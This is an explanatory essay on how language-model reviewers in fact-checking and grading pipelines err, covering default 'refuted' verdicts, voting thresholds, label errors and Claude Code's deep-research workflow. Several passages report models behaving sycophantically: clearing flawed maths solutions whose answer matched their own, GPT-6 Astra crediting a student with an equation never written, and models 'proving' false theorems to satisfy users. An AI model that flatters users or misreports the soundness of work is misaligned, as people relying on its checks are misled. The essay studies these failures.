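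This directly tests a default verdict, though for technical failures rather than a reviewer's doubt. Defaulting to "invalid" did worse because more than 92% of the comments were valid, so a random failure usually affected a valid one. The veto has the same flaw as the tally rule in the SkillsMP *deep-research* file, which can clear a claim because reviewers failed to answer. With fourteen reviewers, though, four rejections become impossible only if at least eleven reviewers fail to answer, which is very unlikely.

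The score that favoured the veto measures how well a rule estimates the share of valid comments. A rule can score well while misjudging many individual comments, as long as its two kinds of error cancel out. At its published rates, the veto would wrongly reject about 248 of the labelled comments and wrongly clear about 313, so the four-vote threshold made the total roughly right. A developer who wanted the least harmful mix of errors might choose a different threshold.

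### Correcting the total instead of the verdicts

Jain and colleagues' other remedy accepts that the reviewers are biased and corrects for it afterwards. Let g be the true share of valid comments by an author model. A reviewer should then approve the share

P = g · TPR + (1 − g) · (1 − TNR).

The first product covers valid comments that it rightly clears, and the second covers invalid comments that it wrongly clears. If both rates are known, the equation can be solved for the true share:

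g = (P + TNR − 1)/(TPR + TNR − 1).

For the reviewer that approves 93.2% of GPT-4's comments, this recovers the true figure of about 86.5%. But when the TNR is low, small errors in the inputs change the result a lot. With a TPR of 96% and a TNR of 25%, the denominator is only 0.21, so an error of 1 point in P shifts the answer by almost 5 points. If the TNR were 20% instead, the formula would give 82% rather than 86.5%.

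The researchers therefore estimated 42 unknowns together: one g for each of the 14 authors, and a TPR and a TNR for each of the 14 reviewers. Their program searches for values that reproduce the 196 approval rates, one for each pair of author and reviewer, while staying close to the human labels where these exist. The best settings gave ten times as much weight to matching the known TNRs as to matching the known TPRs.

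Without any human labels, the largest error was 15.8 points. With labels for one author model, the method matched the best voting rule, and with labels for five, its error on the sixth was 1.2 points on average. This is good, but the six author models had similar results, so averaging the five known shares, without using any reviewer, would miss the sixth by only 2.3 points on average.

The method assumes that a reviewer's two rates are the same for every author model, which may not hold if one model makes subtler mistakes than another. A team could use the method to choose between author models, but it cannot keep a false claim out of a report because it corrects only the total and does not identify which comments are invalid.

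### Reviewers that reject too many true claims

Reviewers can lean the other way on scientific claims. In *When Verification Fails*, Liu, Rao and colleagues (2026) tested eight commercial models on claims about clinical trials, tables and charts. Each dataset had about 200 true and 200 false claims. The false claims usually contain one obvious mistake, such as a changed number or a reversed trend.

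The researchers also had GPT-5-mini write subtler false claims, which they call compositionally infeasible. The most prominent part of such a claim agrees with the evidence, and the mistake appears only when the reader combines several parts of the claim. For example, a claim might report a trial's figures correctly but apply them to patients outside the trial. One researcher checked all 685 claims by hand and kept 583.

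The table shows three models' results on charts, where the rejections of true claims were most frequent.

| Model | True claims cleared | Ordinary false claims rejected | Subtler false claims rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 55.9% | 92.5% | 87.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52.6% | 94.8% | 83.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 75.6% | 87.3% | 60.6% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected almost half of the true claims about charts. It did better on claims about clinical trials, where it accepted 75.7% of the true ones and rejected 91.6% of the ordinary false ones. It still leaned towards rejection, and a default verdict of "refuted" could make that worse.

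All eight models caught fewer of the subtler false claims than of the ordinary ones in all three datasets. Liu and colleagues propose that one shortcut explains both these misses and the rejection of true claims. A model using it checks the most prominent part of a claim, accepts the claim if it finds clear support for that part, and otherwise rejects it. The shortcut catches ordinary false claims because their prominent part is false. It misses false claims whose mistake lies elsewhere, and it rejects true claims when the model has trouble reading a value from a chart.

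A further experiment suggests that the models could not combine the evidence. Giving them the relevant facts as a list produced no consistent improvement, so failing to find the facts was probably not the main problem. Explaining how the facts fit together helped somewhat. Stating the conclusion that follows from them raised the rejection rate for subtler false claims to nearly 100% for the clinical trials and tables. A reviewer that was merely deferring to the author would not need this help with reasoning, although the added text also told the models fairly plainly what was wrong.

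Stricter instructions changed the balance between the two kinds of error. Liu and colleagues told Gemini 3 Flash either to accept a claim only if the evidence supported every part of it, or to reject a claim only if the evidence contradicted it. When they plotted the TPR against the share of false claims accepted, the results for the different instructions lay along one curve, as they would if only the threshold had changed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell on the same curve. The published rates for charts are consistent with this, giving a d' of about 0.96 for Gemini 3 Flash and 1.02 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on true claims and the subtler false ones.

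### Right rejections for the wrong reasons

A reviewer's true negative rate (TNR) counts every invalid item it rejects, even if its objection is mistaken. To measure how often this happens, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o mini answer 198 GPQA Diamond questions and then review its own answers. A stronger model, GPT-5-mini, judged whether each rejection identified the actual mistake.

The published counts imply that 129 of the answers were wrong and that GPT-4o mini rejected 75 of them, a true negative rate (TNR) of 58%. It identified the actual mistake in only 19 of the 75 and rejected the other 56 for the wrong reasons. If the program had used the reviews to correct the answers instead of just discarding them, those 56 reviews would have given it the wrong information.

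When told to accept an answer only if everything in it was supported, GPT-4o mini rejected 88 of the wrong answers, 13 more than without the instruction, and identified the mistake in 24 of them. It also rejected 30 correct answers, up from 26. Liu and colleagues cite 94 "false positives" under this instruction as evidence that it makes the model reject too many correct solutions. But that count includes the 64 wrong answers that the model rejected without identifying the mistake, so it makes the tradeoff look much worse than it was.

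### The strongest models and flawed reasoning

More capable models make fewer of these errors but still make some. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026), Sun, Yeo and colleagues tested nine reasoning models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, on solutions to school and competition mathematics problems. Some solutions reached the right answer through faulty reasoning, which the researchers created by shuffling the steps, deleting an essential step, removing a premise from the question or substituting a circular argument.

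The models graded each solution from 0 to 3, and any grade below 3 counted as a rejection. A group of 195 people graded a set of easier problems the same way.

| Solution | Right verdicts by the models | Right verdicts by people |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, sound reasoning | At least 90.5% | 83.1% |
| Wrong answer, flawed reasoning | At least 97.4% | 80.3% |
| Right answer, flawed reasoning | 25.2% to 83.4% | 74.5% |

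The models showed no agreeableness bias when the final answer was wrong, but they cleared many flawed solutions whose final answer was right. Newer models generally did better. OpenAI's o1 rejected only 25.2% of these flawed solutions, GPT-5 rejected 51.6%, and Claude Fable 5 did best with 83.4%.

Lack of mathematical ability does not explain this, since every model solved at least 94.7% of the problems. Sun and colleagues argue that the ability interferes with reviewing, because a model that works out the answer and sees the same one in the solution then overlooks or excuses flawed reasoning. They call this answer confirmation bias.

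In one example, a boy has 60 toy vehicles and twice as many cars as trucks. The student cites an invented "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" to conclude that there must be 20 trucks, without deriving the number. GPT-6 Astra gave the solution full marks. Its explanation credited the student with an equation the student never wrote and dismissed the principle as unnecessary terminology.

Sun and colleagues found support for this explanation by intervening inside four open models. When they replaced the activations for a valid final answer with those for an invalid one, a substantial share of verdicts flipped, so the answer influenced the judgement of the reasoning. This differs from deference because the models relied on their own solution rather than the author's word.

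The result matters for fact-checking because a claim can be true even when the cited evidence doesn't support it. A reviewer that already knows the claim is true might approve it without reading the source closely, though the experiment did not test this. Some of the flaws in the solutions are also debatable. Many graders would accept a solution that skips a step they can easily fill in, and people were also close to chance on those cases. The comparison with people is uneven because the models were given some harder problems.

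Two other results for strong models come from solving problems, though they are easy to mistake for results about reviewing. *The Yes-Bias in LLM Reasoning* (2026) covers both the grading of solutions and "fake tasks", which are mathematics problems with a built-in contradiction. Its figure of 36.03% sycophantic behaviour for GPT 5.2 comes from the fake tasks, so it is not a rate of false clearances in grading. In *BrokenMath* (2025), GPT-5 produced "proofs" of false theorems in 29.0% of cases. In both tests the model had to solve a problem set by a user, and setting a problem implies that it has a solution.

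The two tests differ on how much ability matters. Excluding the fake tasks that were too hard for GPT 5.2 raised its rate to 70.24%, so lack of skill cannot explain most of its failures. Across the ten models in *BrokenMath*, however, those that solved more of the original problems tended to prove fewer false theorems, with a correlation of −0.62.

### Mistakes in the answer key

Some apparent false clearances are the labeller's mistake. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,749 statements from 14 fact-checking datasets. Each statement came with a document, and the reviewer had to decide whether the document supported it.

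Four models judged every statement. The researchers then inspected 344 cases in which a model had disagreed with the label but three automated judges had found no fault in its reasoning. The label was wrong in 117 of these cases, the statement was ambiguous in 159, and the model was clearly mistaken in 68. These proportions do not apply to all disagreements, because the selection favoured well-reasoned ones.

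Most of the problems affected statements labelled "not attributable". After the researchers corrected the labels and removed ambiguous statements, that group shrank from 869 to 693, while the "attributable" group grew from 872 to 897. In one dataset of news summaries, the number of "not attributable" statements fell from 47 to 21. Under the original labels, a reviewer that correctly judged the mislabelled statements attributable would have received a lower TNR.

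Wrong labels could also have lowered the TNRs that Jain and colleagues measured, particularly where all fourteen reviewers disagreed with the human experts. These cases make up 26% of the comments labeled invalid. Even if all of them were really valid, removing them would raise a TNR of 25% to only 34%, so they alone cannot explain the bias.

The evidence does not settle whether the ambiguous statements are attributable. Without examples in the prompt, OpenAI's o1 still called about 86% of them attributable, GPT-4o about 85% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 56%. Adding nine worked examples lowered these shares to about 60%, 62% and 39%. The examples also improved nearly every model's overall score on the unambiguous statements, so the extra caution did not reduce accuracy there.

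The examples may have worked partly by showing the models how to reason about difficult cases. They may also have moved the threshold for accepting a claim, because six of the nine ended in a rejection (three "not attributable" and three "contradictory") and three in "attributable". Seo and colleagues did not try a set with more acceptances, which could have separated the two effects.

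## Experiments that change the instruction or the verdict rule

No published experiment seems to have given a reviewer the same claims twice, once with "refuted" as the default for uncertain cases and once with another default. The closest experiments instead change a program's rule for unsupported verdicts, the prompt of a sceptical reviewer, the definition of "refuted", or the question the reviewer must answer. Some report only overall accuracy, but we can often calculate the two kinds of error from the published counts.

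### Overruling a verdict that lacks evidence

Pavlíček and colleagues measured the drawbacks of their program's checks. They used 293 claims from *FEVER*, its harder successor FEVER 2.0 and *AVeriTeC*, with a 9-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 as the reviewer. To separate errors of judgement from failed searches, they first gave the program small collections containing only passages the annotators had relied on. A single search then returned all the evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any.

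The program still answered "not enough information" for 34 claims whose correct label was "supported" or "refuted". The reviewer had all the evidence for 33 of these. It abstained on 15 and reached a verdict on the other 18, but the program overrode those verdicts.

The researchers had saved each reply as it stood before the program changed it, so they could count what each check did.

| Check | Verdicts overruled | Correct verdicts lost | Wrong verdicts put right | Wrong before and after |
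|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one passage points the same way as the verdict | 9 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| The passages establish who said what, and when | 10 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| A "conflicting evidence" verdict goes with passages on both sides, and the reverse | 5 | 0 | 3 | 2 |

Nearly all the loss in accuracy was on *AVeriTeC*, where the reviewer's verdicts were right on 71 of 100 claims and the program's verdicts, after the checks, were right on 65. Answering "refuted" every time would have been right on 66. The checks added one correct verdict on *FEVER* and left the total unchanged on FEVER 2.0. Random variation between runs cannot explain the loss, because the comparison uses the same replies before and after the checks. However, the researchers had used these claims while developing the system, so the figures may not carry over to new claims.

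The check on who said what did the most harm, partly because words on a list of reporting verbs trigger it. It ran on a claim that the first coronavirus case in Milwaukee County "had been declared" by a certain date, and it blocked a correct refutation. It also ran on "35% of revenue goes to states", because the program matched "states" as a verb. Pavlíček and colleagues accept that this defect needs repair. They report it because it had looked like overcaution by the reviewer in the final accuracy figures.

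The checks look better if the program passes on only supported claims. Blocking the Milwaukee refutation then does no harm, since the claim stays out either way. The Labor Day claim falls in the last column of the table because "supported" and "not enough information" are both wrong labels for it, but the check stopped a false claim that would otherwise have been passed on. The same happened with all five claims in that cell, where the reviewer's reasoning concluded that the claim was false but its verdict was "supported". In the table, the first check made three correct verdicts wrong and corrected one. It also kept five false claims from the reader, along with two or three valid ones.

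A different rule could also have fixed the label. If all the passages that the reviewer assessed with confidence point to "refuted", the program could return that verdict. This rule would have given the right answer for Labor Day and the other four claims. In a separate test of ten reviewers, Pavlíček and colleagues found 27 such contradictions, and the passages pointed to the correct label in 19. In the other eight, the rule would have replaced an abstention with a wrong verdict.

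### The same replies with "refuted" as the default

The published counts also allow a rough comparison of two defaults. If the program had printed "refuted" wherever it printed "not enough information", its accuracy on *AVeriTeC* would have risen from 65% to 78%, because 19 of the 30 claims it gave that label were refuted and six really lacked evidence. On *FEVER*, the change would have corrected three labels and made 24 correct ones wrong, so accuracy would have fallen from 81% to 60%.

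The reviewer was the same in these two results. The correct label was "refuted" for two thirds of the *AVeriTeC* claims and a third of the *FEVER* claims, and in each dataset the default that matched the more common label did better.

Neither change would move any claim into or out of "supported", so if a program publishes only supported claims, the two defaults produce the same false clearances and the same false rejections. The difference matters if readers see the verdicts, because they would be told that the evidence refuted 24 of the *FEVER* claims when it did not settle them.

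This calculation only changes labels after the reviewer has finished. Putting "refuted if uncertain" in the prompt could also change how the reviewer reads the evidence, and that effect still needs an experiment.

### When reviewers abstain and when they don't

In most of the 15 abstentions that came from the reviewer itself, the reviewer applied a stricter standard of proof than the annotators did. For example, one passage described *Conquest of the Planet of the Apes* as a science-fiction film, but the reviewer did not conclude from this that the film wasn't horror. The annotators, unlike the reviewer, counted four *AVeriTeC* claims as refuted because they came from satirical or fabricated news sites. Another four needed a further step, such as dividing one stated number by another to check a percentage. These categories are only a guide, because Claude proposed them and nobody independently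 validated them. The cases resemble the disagreement over whether "Shakira is Canadian" is refuted, and the prompt could settle them by stating which inferences count.

Larger models did not abstain less. Ten reviewers read identical packets of evidence, and each abstained, or had its verdict overruled, on 17 to 82 of the 215 claims with a decisive label. The 9-billion-parameter Qwen model had the lowest count, 17, while the versions with 27 and 122 billion parameters had 37 and 28.

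Across the ten reviewers, the checks overturned 57 correct verdicts and corrected 22 wrong ones. The net effect varied greatly between reviewers. Qwen 9B gained four correct verdicts overall, in a version without the check on who said what. Meta's Muse Glimmer lost 15, largely because it often labelled a claim supported while also marking the evidence as covering too little of it. A developer who changes the reviewer therefore needs to measure the effect of the checks again.

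The results also changed when the program searched all of Wikipedia instead of a small store. Of the claims labelled "not enough information", it got six of 34 right on *FEVER*, down from 24, and eight of 31 on FEVER 2.0, down from 25. The small stores often held nothing on the subject, which made abstaining easy. The full search found related pages, and the reviewer usually judged that they supported or refuted the claim. The checks let these verdicts through because the reviewer had also marked a passage as matching. Some of the verdicts may have been justified, but Pavlíček and colleagues did not investigate this.

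Telling a reviewer about an undecided label does not ensure that it uses the label. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) tested a prompt that lists four conditions for the verdict "conflicting", forbids turning that verdict into "refutes", and gives three worked examples that all end in "conflicting". The judges still used the undecided verdicts too rarely. The paper treats its error rates as a lower bound because the prompt steers judges so strongly towards "conflicting". The Qwen reviewer had a similar problem, and its program labelled none of the six conflicting claims in the *AVeriTeC* sample correctly.

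A reviewer can be given a sceptical role without a default verdict of "refuted". In *LLM-as-an-Improver* (2026), a reviewer decides whether another model has met one requirement of a task. The prompt calls the reviewer a "skeptical falsification auditor" but requires concrete support for "satisfied" and a concrete counterexample for "violated". If the evidence is missing or ambiguous, the verdict should be "unknown". The program enforces this default by changing either decisive verdict to "unknown" when the reviewer doesn't cite valid evidence.

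### A sceptic that the others can outvote

In *More Debate, Same Evidence*, Ji (2026) tested a panel of three agents, all running on GPT-5.5 Chat. A sceptic looked for contradictions and unsupported parts, an advocate accepted paraphrases and direct inferences, and a domain expert checked details such as names and quantities. Each agent judged whether the evidence supported a claim, read the others' arguments and voted again. A fixed program then combined the votes into "grounded", "not grounded" or an abstention.

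If two of the three agents agree on "grounded" or "not grounded", the program uses their verdict. Otherwise, the sceptic has a veto. When all three choose one of those verdicts, at least two must agree, so the veto can only matter when an agent abstains. For example, the sceptic's verdict prevails if it rejects a claim, the advocate accepts it and the expert abstains. If the advocate and the expert both accept the claim, the program accepts it even if the sceptic rejects it.

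This matters more because the advocate and the expert tended to make the same mistakes. Their errors had a correlation of 0.67 to 0.93 across the six datasets, where 1 means that two agents always err on the same claims. On WiCE, which contains claims from Wikipedia, the correlation was 0.93 for that pair and only 0.29 for the sceptic and the advocate. The sceptic's judgement differed most from the advocate's on this dataset, but the other two agents could still outvote it. Ji kept the order of the rules fixed, so the experiment does not show how many valid claims a stronger veto would reject.

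Ji also used a program to rewrite the agents' prompts. One rewrite, the closest to a test of a "refuted" default, instructed the sceptic to answer "not grounded" instead of abstaining when support was missing. On 120 new claims, the panel's accuracy rose from 53.3% to 59.2%, which is seven more claims judged correctly.

The panel had abstained on all seven with the original prompt. Since the scoring counted every abstention as an error, replacing one with a decisive verdict could not lower the score. The rewrite also told the sceptic not to reject valid paraphrases and direct inferences, which pushes in the opposite direction, and Ji did not test the two changes separately. The gain could also be luck, because Ji had tried seven alternatives and the result was no longer statistically significant after correcting for that (p ≈ 0.11). A second sample of 120 claims showed a similar gain of five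 points, but accuracy with the original prompt varied by about 3.3 points between runs.

The remaining errors suggest that this panel did not need a stricter default. With the rewritten prompt, it misjudged 49 of the 120 claims, including 40 supported claims that it rejected. Half of the claims were supported, so it accepted at most 20 of those 60, a TPR of no more than 33%. It wrongly accepted at most nine of the other 60. The sample may have been unusually hard, since the panel's accuracy in the main experiment averaged about 74% over the six datasets. Still, on claims like these, making the panel more willing to accept could have corrected many more errors than making it stricter.

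### Counting a failed search as a refutation

Ai, Wu and colleagues (2026) built this default into their definition of "refute". In *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?*, they collected 718 claims from five expert databases on molecular biology, astronomy and nuclear physics. A reviewer should answer "refute" if the evidence contradicts the claim or if "a thorough search yields no evidence that substantiates the claim". "Uncertain" applies when relevant evidence exists but does not settle the question.

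They argue that a claim bears the burden of proof, and compare this to a statistical test, which keeps the null hypothesis until there is enough evidence to reject it. They say "refute" means that the evidence does not justify accepting the claim, not that the claim is false. The comparison supports that weaker meaning, because failing to reject a null hypothesis does not show that it is true. "Not established" would be a more accurate name for this verdict.

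The definition calls for a thorough search, but a reviewer can easily apply it after only a short one. One of the databases, ConnectomeDB, supplied 305 claims about pairs of molecules that carry signals between cells. Experts had accepted 184 of these claims and rejected 121. The table shows approximate results for Claude Sonnet 4.6, calculated from the published accuracy figures.

| What the model could consult | Supported claims it labelled "support" | Rejected claims it labelled "refute" | Abstentions |
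|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 42% | 70% | 25% |
| Five abstracts from one search | 21% | 89% | 12% |
| Repeated searches with ProClaim | 82% | 72% | 5% |

Giving the model five abstracts halved the share of supported claims that it accepted. Ai and colleagues explain that the model found no explicit support in so little text and treated that absence as a refutation. Their system, ProClaim, searches several times, stores the relevant facts with their sources, and uses a small trained model to judge whether it has enough evidence. ProClaim accepted far more of the supported claims than the model with five abstracts did. It also refuted fewer of the rejected claims, since the model with five abstracts refuted most claims of either kind.

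The effect was even stronger on 85 claims about isomeric states, which are relatively long-lived excited states of atomic nuclei. Experts regard 77 of these states as established and eight as disproved. With five abstracts, Gemini 2.5 Flash refuted the claims about all eight disproved states, but its scores imply that it accepted the claims about only seven of the 77 established ones.

All the systems used this definition of "refute", so the experiment cannot show how they would have done if a failed search had meant "not enough information". The answer key also doesn't test the definition directly, because the experts mostly had positive reasons for rejecting a claim, for example that the molecules interact inside a cell, that a supposed planet was a false positive, or that a journal had retracted the paper. In a set of claims about proteins, the researchers made 33 of the 63 "refute" claims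 by changing "activates" to "inhibits" or the reverse. A model that answers "refute" because it found nothing is therefore marked correct only when someone else had another reason to reject the claim.

Whether a failed search justifies rejection depends on how likely the search was to succeed. Let q be the probability that a claim is valid before the search, and r the probability that the search finds support if the claim is valid. If the search never finds support for an invalid claim, then after finding nothing the probability that the claim is valid is

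q(1 − r) / [q(1 − r) + (1 − q)].

When Pavlíček and colleagues searched all of Wikipedia, they delivered the complete evidence to the reviewer for 54 of 66 *FEVER* claims, so r, the probability that a search finds the evidence for a valid claim, might be about 0.82. If q, the probability that the claim is valid before the search, is 0.5, a failed search lowers that probability to 15%, and rejecting the claim is reasonable for most purposes. If q is 0.9, the probability after a failed search is still 62%, so the claim is more likely to be valid than not.

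A failed search is very weak evidence against a claim if the search usually misses support that exists. Of 99 *AVeriTeC* claims, there were only six for which the reviewer received something from every page the annotators had cited. If r, the chance that the search finds support for a valid claim, were also 0.06, a failed search would lower a probability of 50% to just 48%. The true value is probably higher because other pages can also support a claim. Even so, developers should estimate roughly how often a program's search finds support for valid claims before they let it count a failed search as evidence.

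### When the reviewer cannot tell that a search fell short

A reviewer usually relies on the search tool to report how thorough a search was. Jeffries (2026), in *Who Verifies the Tools?*, studied a research assistant for an archive of 17,807 historical documents. One tool read at most the first million characters of a text, but when it found nothing it reported "Searched the FULL text". In one document, the search term first appeared at character 1,000,072. A reviewer instructed to treat a thorough but fruitless search as a refutation would reject the true claim that this document contains the term.

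Another tool listed 20 documents for the year 1920 and reported that it had found 20, when the archive held 4,772. Jeffries wrote a false answer for each case, such as that the archive has exactly 20 documents for 1920, and had three models check it against the tool's report. With the original reports, all three models accepted all 30 answers that depended on an undisclosed search limit, a shortened list or an estimated page number. After Jeffries added the missing information to the reports, all three rejected all 30 answers. Some of the new reports also included instructions on what not to conclude, so the added facts may not account for the whole effect.

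Clearer wording helped much less when an answer mixed up document numbers and scanned-page numbers. The three models each judged ten false answers of this kind. They accepted 18 of 30 before the change and 14 of 30 after it, even though the new reports labelled the document numbers.

In a further test, Jeffries took 46 false answers that models had produced from the misleading reports. Two reviewers judged each answer under four conditions. They were asked either whether the answer was supported or whether it was correct, and they saw either the tool's report alone or the report with the missing facts. The table shows how often they accepted the false answers.

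| Question | Tool's report only | Report and missing facts |
|---|---|---|
| Is the answer supported? | 96% | 61% |
| Is the answer correct? | 98% | 0% |

Asking reviewers whether the answer was correct did not help on its own, because nothing in the report suggested a mistake. A "refuted if uncertain" rule would probably have failed too, since the reviewers had little reason for doubt. Once they had the missing facts, it mattered a great deal which question they were asked, because a reviewer asked only whether an answer is supported can reasonably ignore facts that the author never saw.

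Every answer in this test was false, so the test measures only how often reviewers accepted false answers. A reviewer that rejected everything once it received extra facts would also have scored 0%. The test shows that the reviewers could catch these mistakes, but not how many true answers they would have rejected under the same conditions.

### Instructions that make a reviewer stricter

Critical instructions can also make a reviewer reject correct work. When Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a strict prompt, it rejected 68% of wrong answers, up from 58%, and 43% of correct ones, up from 38%.

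That was a good trade-off for most uses on the science questions, where about two thirds of the answers were wrong. If nine answers in ten were correct, the prompt would, at the same rates, prevent about 10 false clearances per 1,000 answers and add about 52 false rejections. It would then be worthwhile only if a false clearance were more than about five times as bad as a false rejection. The prompt sets a standard of proof, and telling the model to look for faults instead might have a stronger effect.

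Varying the order in which the agents spoke in Ji's panel provides another hint. The panel leaned towards "not grounded" when the sceptic went first and towards "grounded" when the advocate did. Accuracy varied by 1.6 to 8.0 points across the six possible orders, depending on the dataset. These figures combine both kinds of error, so they don't show how many valid claims were lost when the sceptic went first.

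A rule that every part of a claim needs support becomes harsher as claims get longer. Ji joined WiCE claims in sets of four and counted each combined claim as supported only if all four parts were. The panel cleared 79.5% of the supported individual claims but only 3.8% of the supported four-part claims. If it had judged each part independently at the first rate, it would have cleared about 40% of the four-part claims. The sceptic is probably not the only cause of the low rate, because GPT-5 mini without a panel cleared just 0.2% of them. Splitting a long claim before review would at least show which part the reviewer objects to.

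Some reviewer models reject a lot of correct work even without an instruction to be critical. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of models that mark answers, cites a language model that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers to mathematics problems and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. On a different test, AceMath-7B-RM, a model built for scoring mathematics, accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. A high rate of false rejections under a critical instruction therefore doesn't show that the instruction caused them. The experiment also has to test the same reviewer on the same items without the instruction.

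## Default verdicts in working fact-checking systems

Claude Code has a built-in command, deep-research, that researches a question on the web and checks what it finds before writing a report. Its reviewers reject a claim when they are uncertain. The SkillsMP file described earlier imitates this workflow. The original is a program, and users can read its default verdict and voting rule before they run it.

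The program runs on a feature called dynamic workflows, in which a script directs many model calls at once. Two Anthropic staff members introduced the feature in *A harness for every task*, posted on 2 June 2026, and wrote that it had been released the week before. A user's article, *Trying Dynamic Workflow in Claude Code*, reproduces the script from around version 2.1.154 of Claude Code, the first to include the feature. Anthropic's undated documentation mentions version 2.1.305, so it probably describes a later version of the program.

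### Claude Code's deep-research workflow

The workflow starts by splitting the question into about five search angles. For each angle, one agent searches the web and returns up to six results. The program removes duplicates and fetches about 15 pages. From each page, a model extracts two to five checkable claims, each with a quotation, and rates the importance of the claim and the quality of the source. The program ranks the claims by these ratings and sends at most 25 to the reviewers. Fifteen pages could yield 75 claims, so the program could drop as many as 50 unchecked.

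As in the SkillsMP version, three reviewers try to refute each claim, two refutations remove it, and the prompt includes the sentence "Default to refuted=true if uncertain." The review takes up to 75 model calls. Each reviewer sees the research question, the claim, the quotation, the source's address and quality rating, and the number of refutations that will remove the claim. Reviewers should also search the web for contradicting evidence.

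Each reviewer also reports its confidence as high, medium or low, but this does not affect the vote. A refutation that follows only from the default therefore counts as much as one backed by a contradicting source. The program uses confidence to choose which favourable reviewer's evidence to pass to the model that writes the report. That model also receives the rejected claims and their votes, which the program returns in a separate list.

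Anthropic confirms in its documentation that the workflow searches from several angles, cross-checks the sources, and leaves out claims that fail the check. It does not state the number of reviewers, the threshold or the default verdict there. Those details come from the user's copy of the script, and Anthropic may have changed them since.

### What three votes do to the errors

Neither the script nor the documentation includes error rates, so the effect of the voting rule has to be worked out from assumed ones. Suppose each reviewer refutes 20% of true claims and 60% of false ones, and the reviewers err independently. These are the rates of Reviewer B in the earlier invented example. If r is the chance that one reviewer refutes a claim, the chance that at least two of three do so is

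3r²(1 − r) + r³.

This gives 10.4% for true claims and 64.8% for false ones. If a single refutation were enough to remove a claim, the chance of removal would be 1 − (1 − r)³, which is 48.8% for true claims and 93.6% for false ones. The table applies these rules and two others to 900 true claims and 100 false ones.

| Rule | True claims rejected | False claims rejected | False rejections | False clearances |
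|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 20.0% | 60.0% | 180 | 40 |
| Two of three must refute | 10.4% | 64.8% | 94 | 35 |
| One refutation of three is enough | 48.8% | 93.6% | 439 | 6 |
| All three must refute | 0.8% | 21.6% | 7 | 78 |
| Two must refute, one vote missing | 4.0% | 36.0% | 36 | 64 |

Requiring two of three reviewers to refute a claim leads to fewer false clearances and fewer false rejections than using a single reviewer. Requiring only one refutation instead of two prevents about 29 false clearances but adds about 346 false rejections, so it is better only if a false clearance is more than 12 times as bad as a false rejection. Requiring all three to refute is better than requiring two only if a false clearance is less than twice as bad as a false rejection. For a research summary, Anthropic's choice to require two seems sensible if reviewers perform roughly like this.

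Majority voting can do harm when each reviewer rejects fewer than half of false claims. With three independent reviewers, a two-of-three vote raises a 60% rejection rate for false claims to 64.8%, but would lower a 40% rate to 35.2%. Most of the reviewers that Jain and colleagues tested caught less than 25% of invalid comments. Three independent reviewers that each caught 25% would together catch only about 16%.

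The default verdict could raise each reviewer's accuracy on false claims above 50%, at which point a majority vote would improve it further. It could also push the rejection rate for true claims above 50%, and the vote would then increase those errors. For example, if three reviewers each refuted 60% of true claims and their errors were independent, a majority vote would refute 64.8% of them. A developer therefore needs to measure each reviewer's accuracy on true and false claims, using the actual prompt, before choosing how many votes to require.

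### Mistakes that reviewers share

All of this arithmetic assumes that reviewers make mistakes independently. Suppose instead that 60 of the 100 false claims contain a flaw that every reviewer notices, and the other 40 contain a flaw that none of them can detect. Each reviewer still refutes 60% of the false claims, but the panel also refutes 60%, whether it requires one, two or three refutations, because the reviewers always vote the same way.

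Real panels probably lie somewhere between these cases. If the three reviewers gave identical verdicts on half of the claims and independent ones on the rest, the two-of-three rule would reject 15.2% of true claims and 62.4% of false ones. That is half the improvement over a single reviewer that fully independent reviewers would give. The one-refutation rule would reject 34.4% of true claims and 76.8% of false ones, so it would reject fewer true claims than in the table but miss many more false ones.

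The three reviewers in the deep-research script could make the same mistakes for many reasons. Their prompts are identical apart from the voter's number, and the script does not assign them different models. They also receive the same quotation and source rating, so if another model has rated a poor source too highly, all three start from that rating. They search the web separately and could find different evidence, which would make their verdicts more independent, but nothing published about the workflow shows how often this happens.

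A different model, or a reviewer with a different task, might detect a flaw that all three reviewers miss. That reviewer might check only dates, or only whether the quotation appears on the page.

### Missing votes and missing evidence

The script treats a missing vote as an abstention, whether the user skipped it or the call failed. Rejecting a claim still takes two refutations, so if one vote is missing, both remaining reviewers must refute the claim. This makes the panel more lenient, even though the prompt tells every reviewer to be strict. The chance of rejection is then r², which is 4% for true claims and 36% for false ones.

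If two or three votes are missing, however, the script rejects the claim, because a claim needs at least two valid votes to pass. The SkillsMP tally rule has no such minimum.

The safeguard keeps unchecked claims out of the report's findings, but the script then puts them on the same list as the refuted ones. A claim with one favourable vote and no refutations would appear there as 1–0. If a rate limit stopped every reviewer, the program would report that adversarial verification had refuted all the claims and suggest that the sources might be poor. A user might then abandon a good question.

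According to Anthropic's documentation, the report instead lists a claim as unverified when the reviewers cannot check it, for example after a rate limit or other error. The default is still cautious, because the claim doesn't count as confirmed, but the report tells the reader what happened. From version 2.1.271, a run that reaches the user's usage limit can pause until the limit resets, which should leave fewer votes missing.

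Missing evidence needs a separate rule because the reviewer has completed its check and found nothing. *Adversarial Frame*, an unsigned guide for developers updated on 10 June 2026, recommends a verdict of "no" in this case. Developers should first list which kinds of evidence count and which tempting substitutes do not. In the guide's example, a fact about a company must come from an annual or quarterly filing, so a press release attached to another filing is not enough. The guide advises this approach when false approvals do more harm than false rejections, and advises against it when strict rules would reject too many acceptable answers.

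Such a default does not ensure that the evidence supports the claim. The guide's sample code returns "no" if no evidence of an accepted kind exists and "yes" if there is at least one such item, without checking what the item contains. A filing that contradicted the claim would therefore produce a "yes". The code is only an illustration, but a real system could make the same mistake if it treated the presence of a source as support.

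### When the claim is an alleged error

The effect of a default verdict of "refuted" depends on what the reviewer is judging. In deep research, refuting a claim keeps it out of the report, so the default protects readers from false statements. In a search for software bugs, the claim is that the code contains a bug, and refuting it leaves the code unchanged, so the same default can leave real bugs unfixed.

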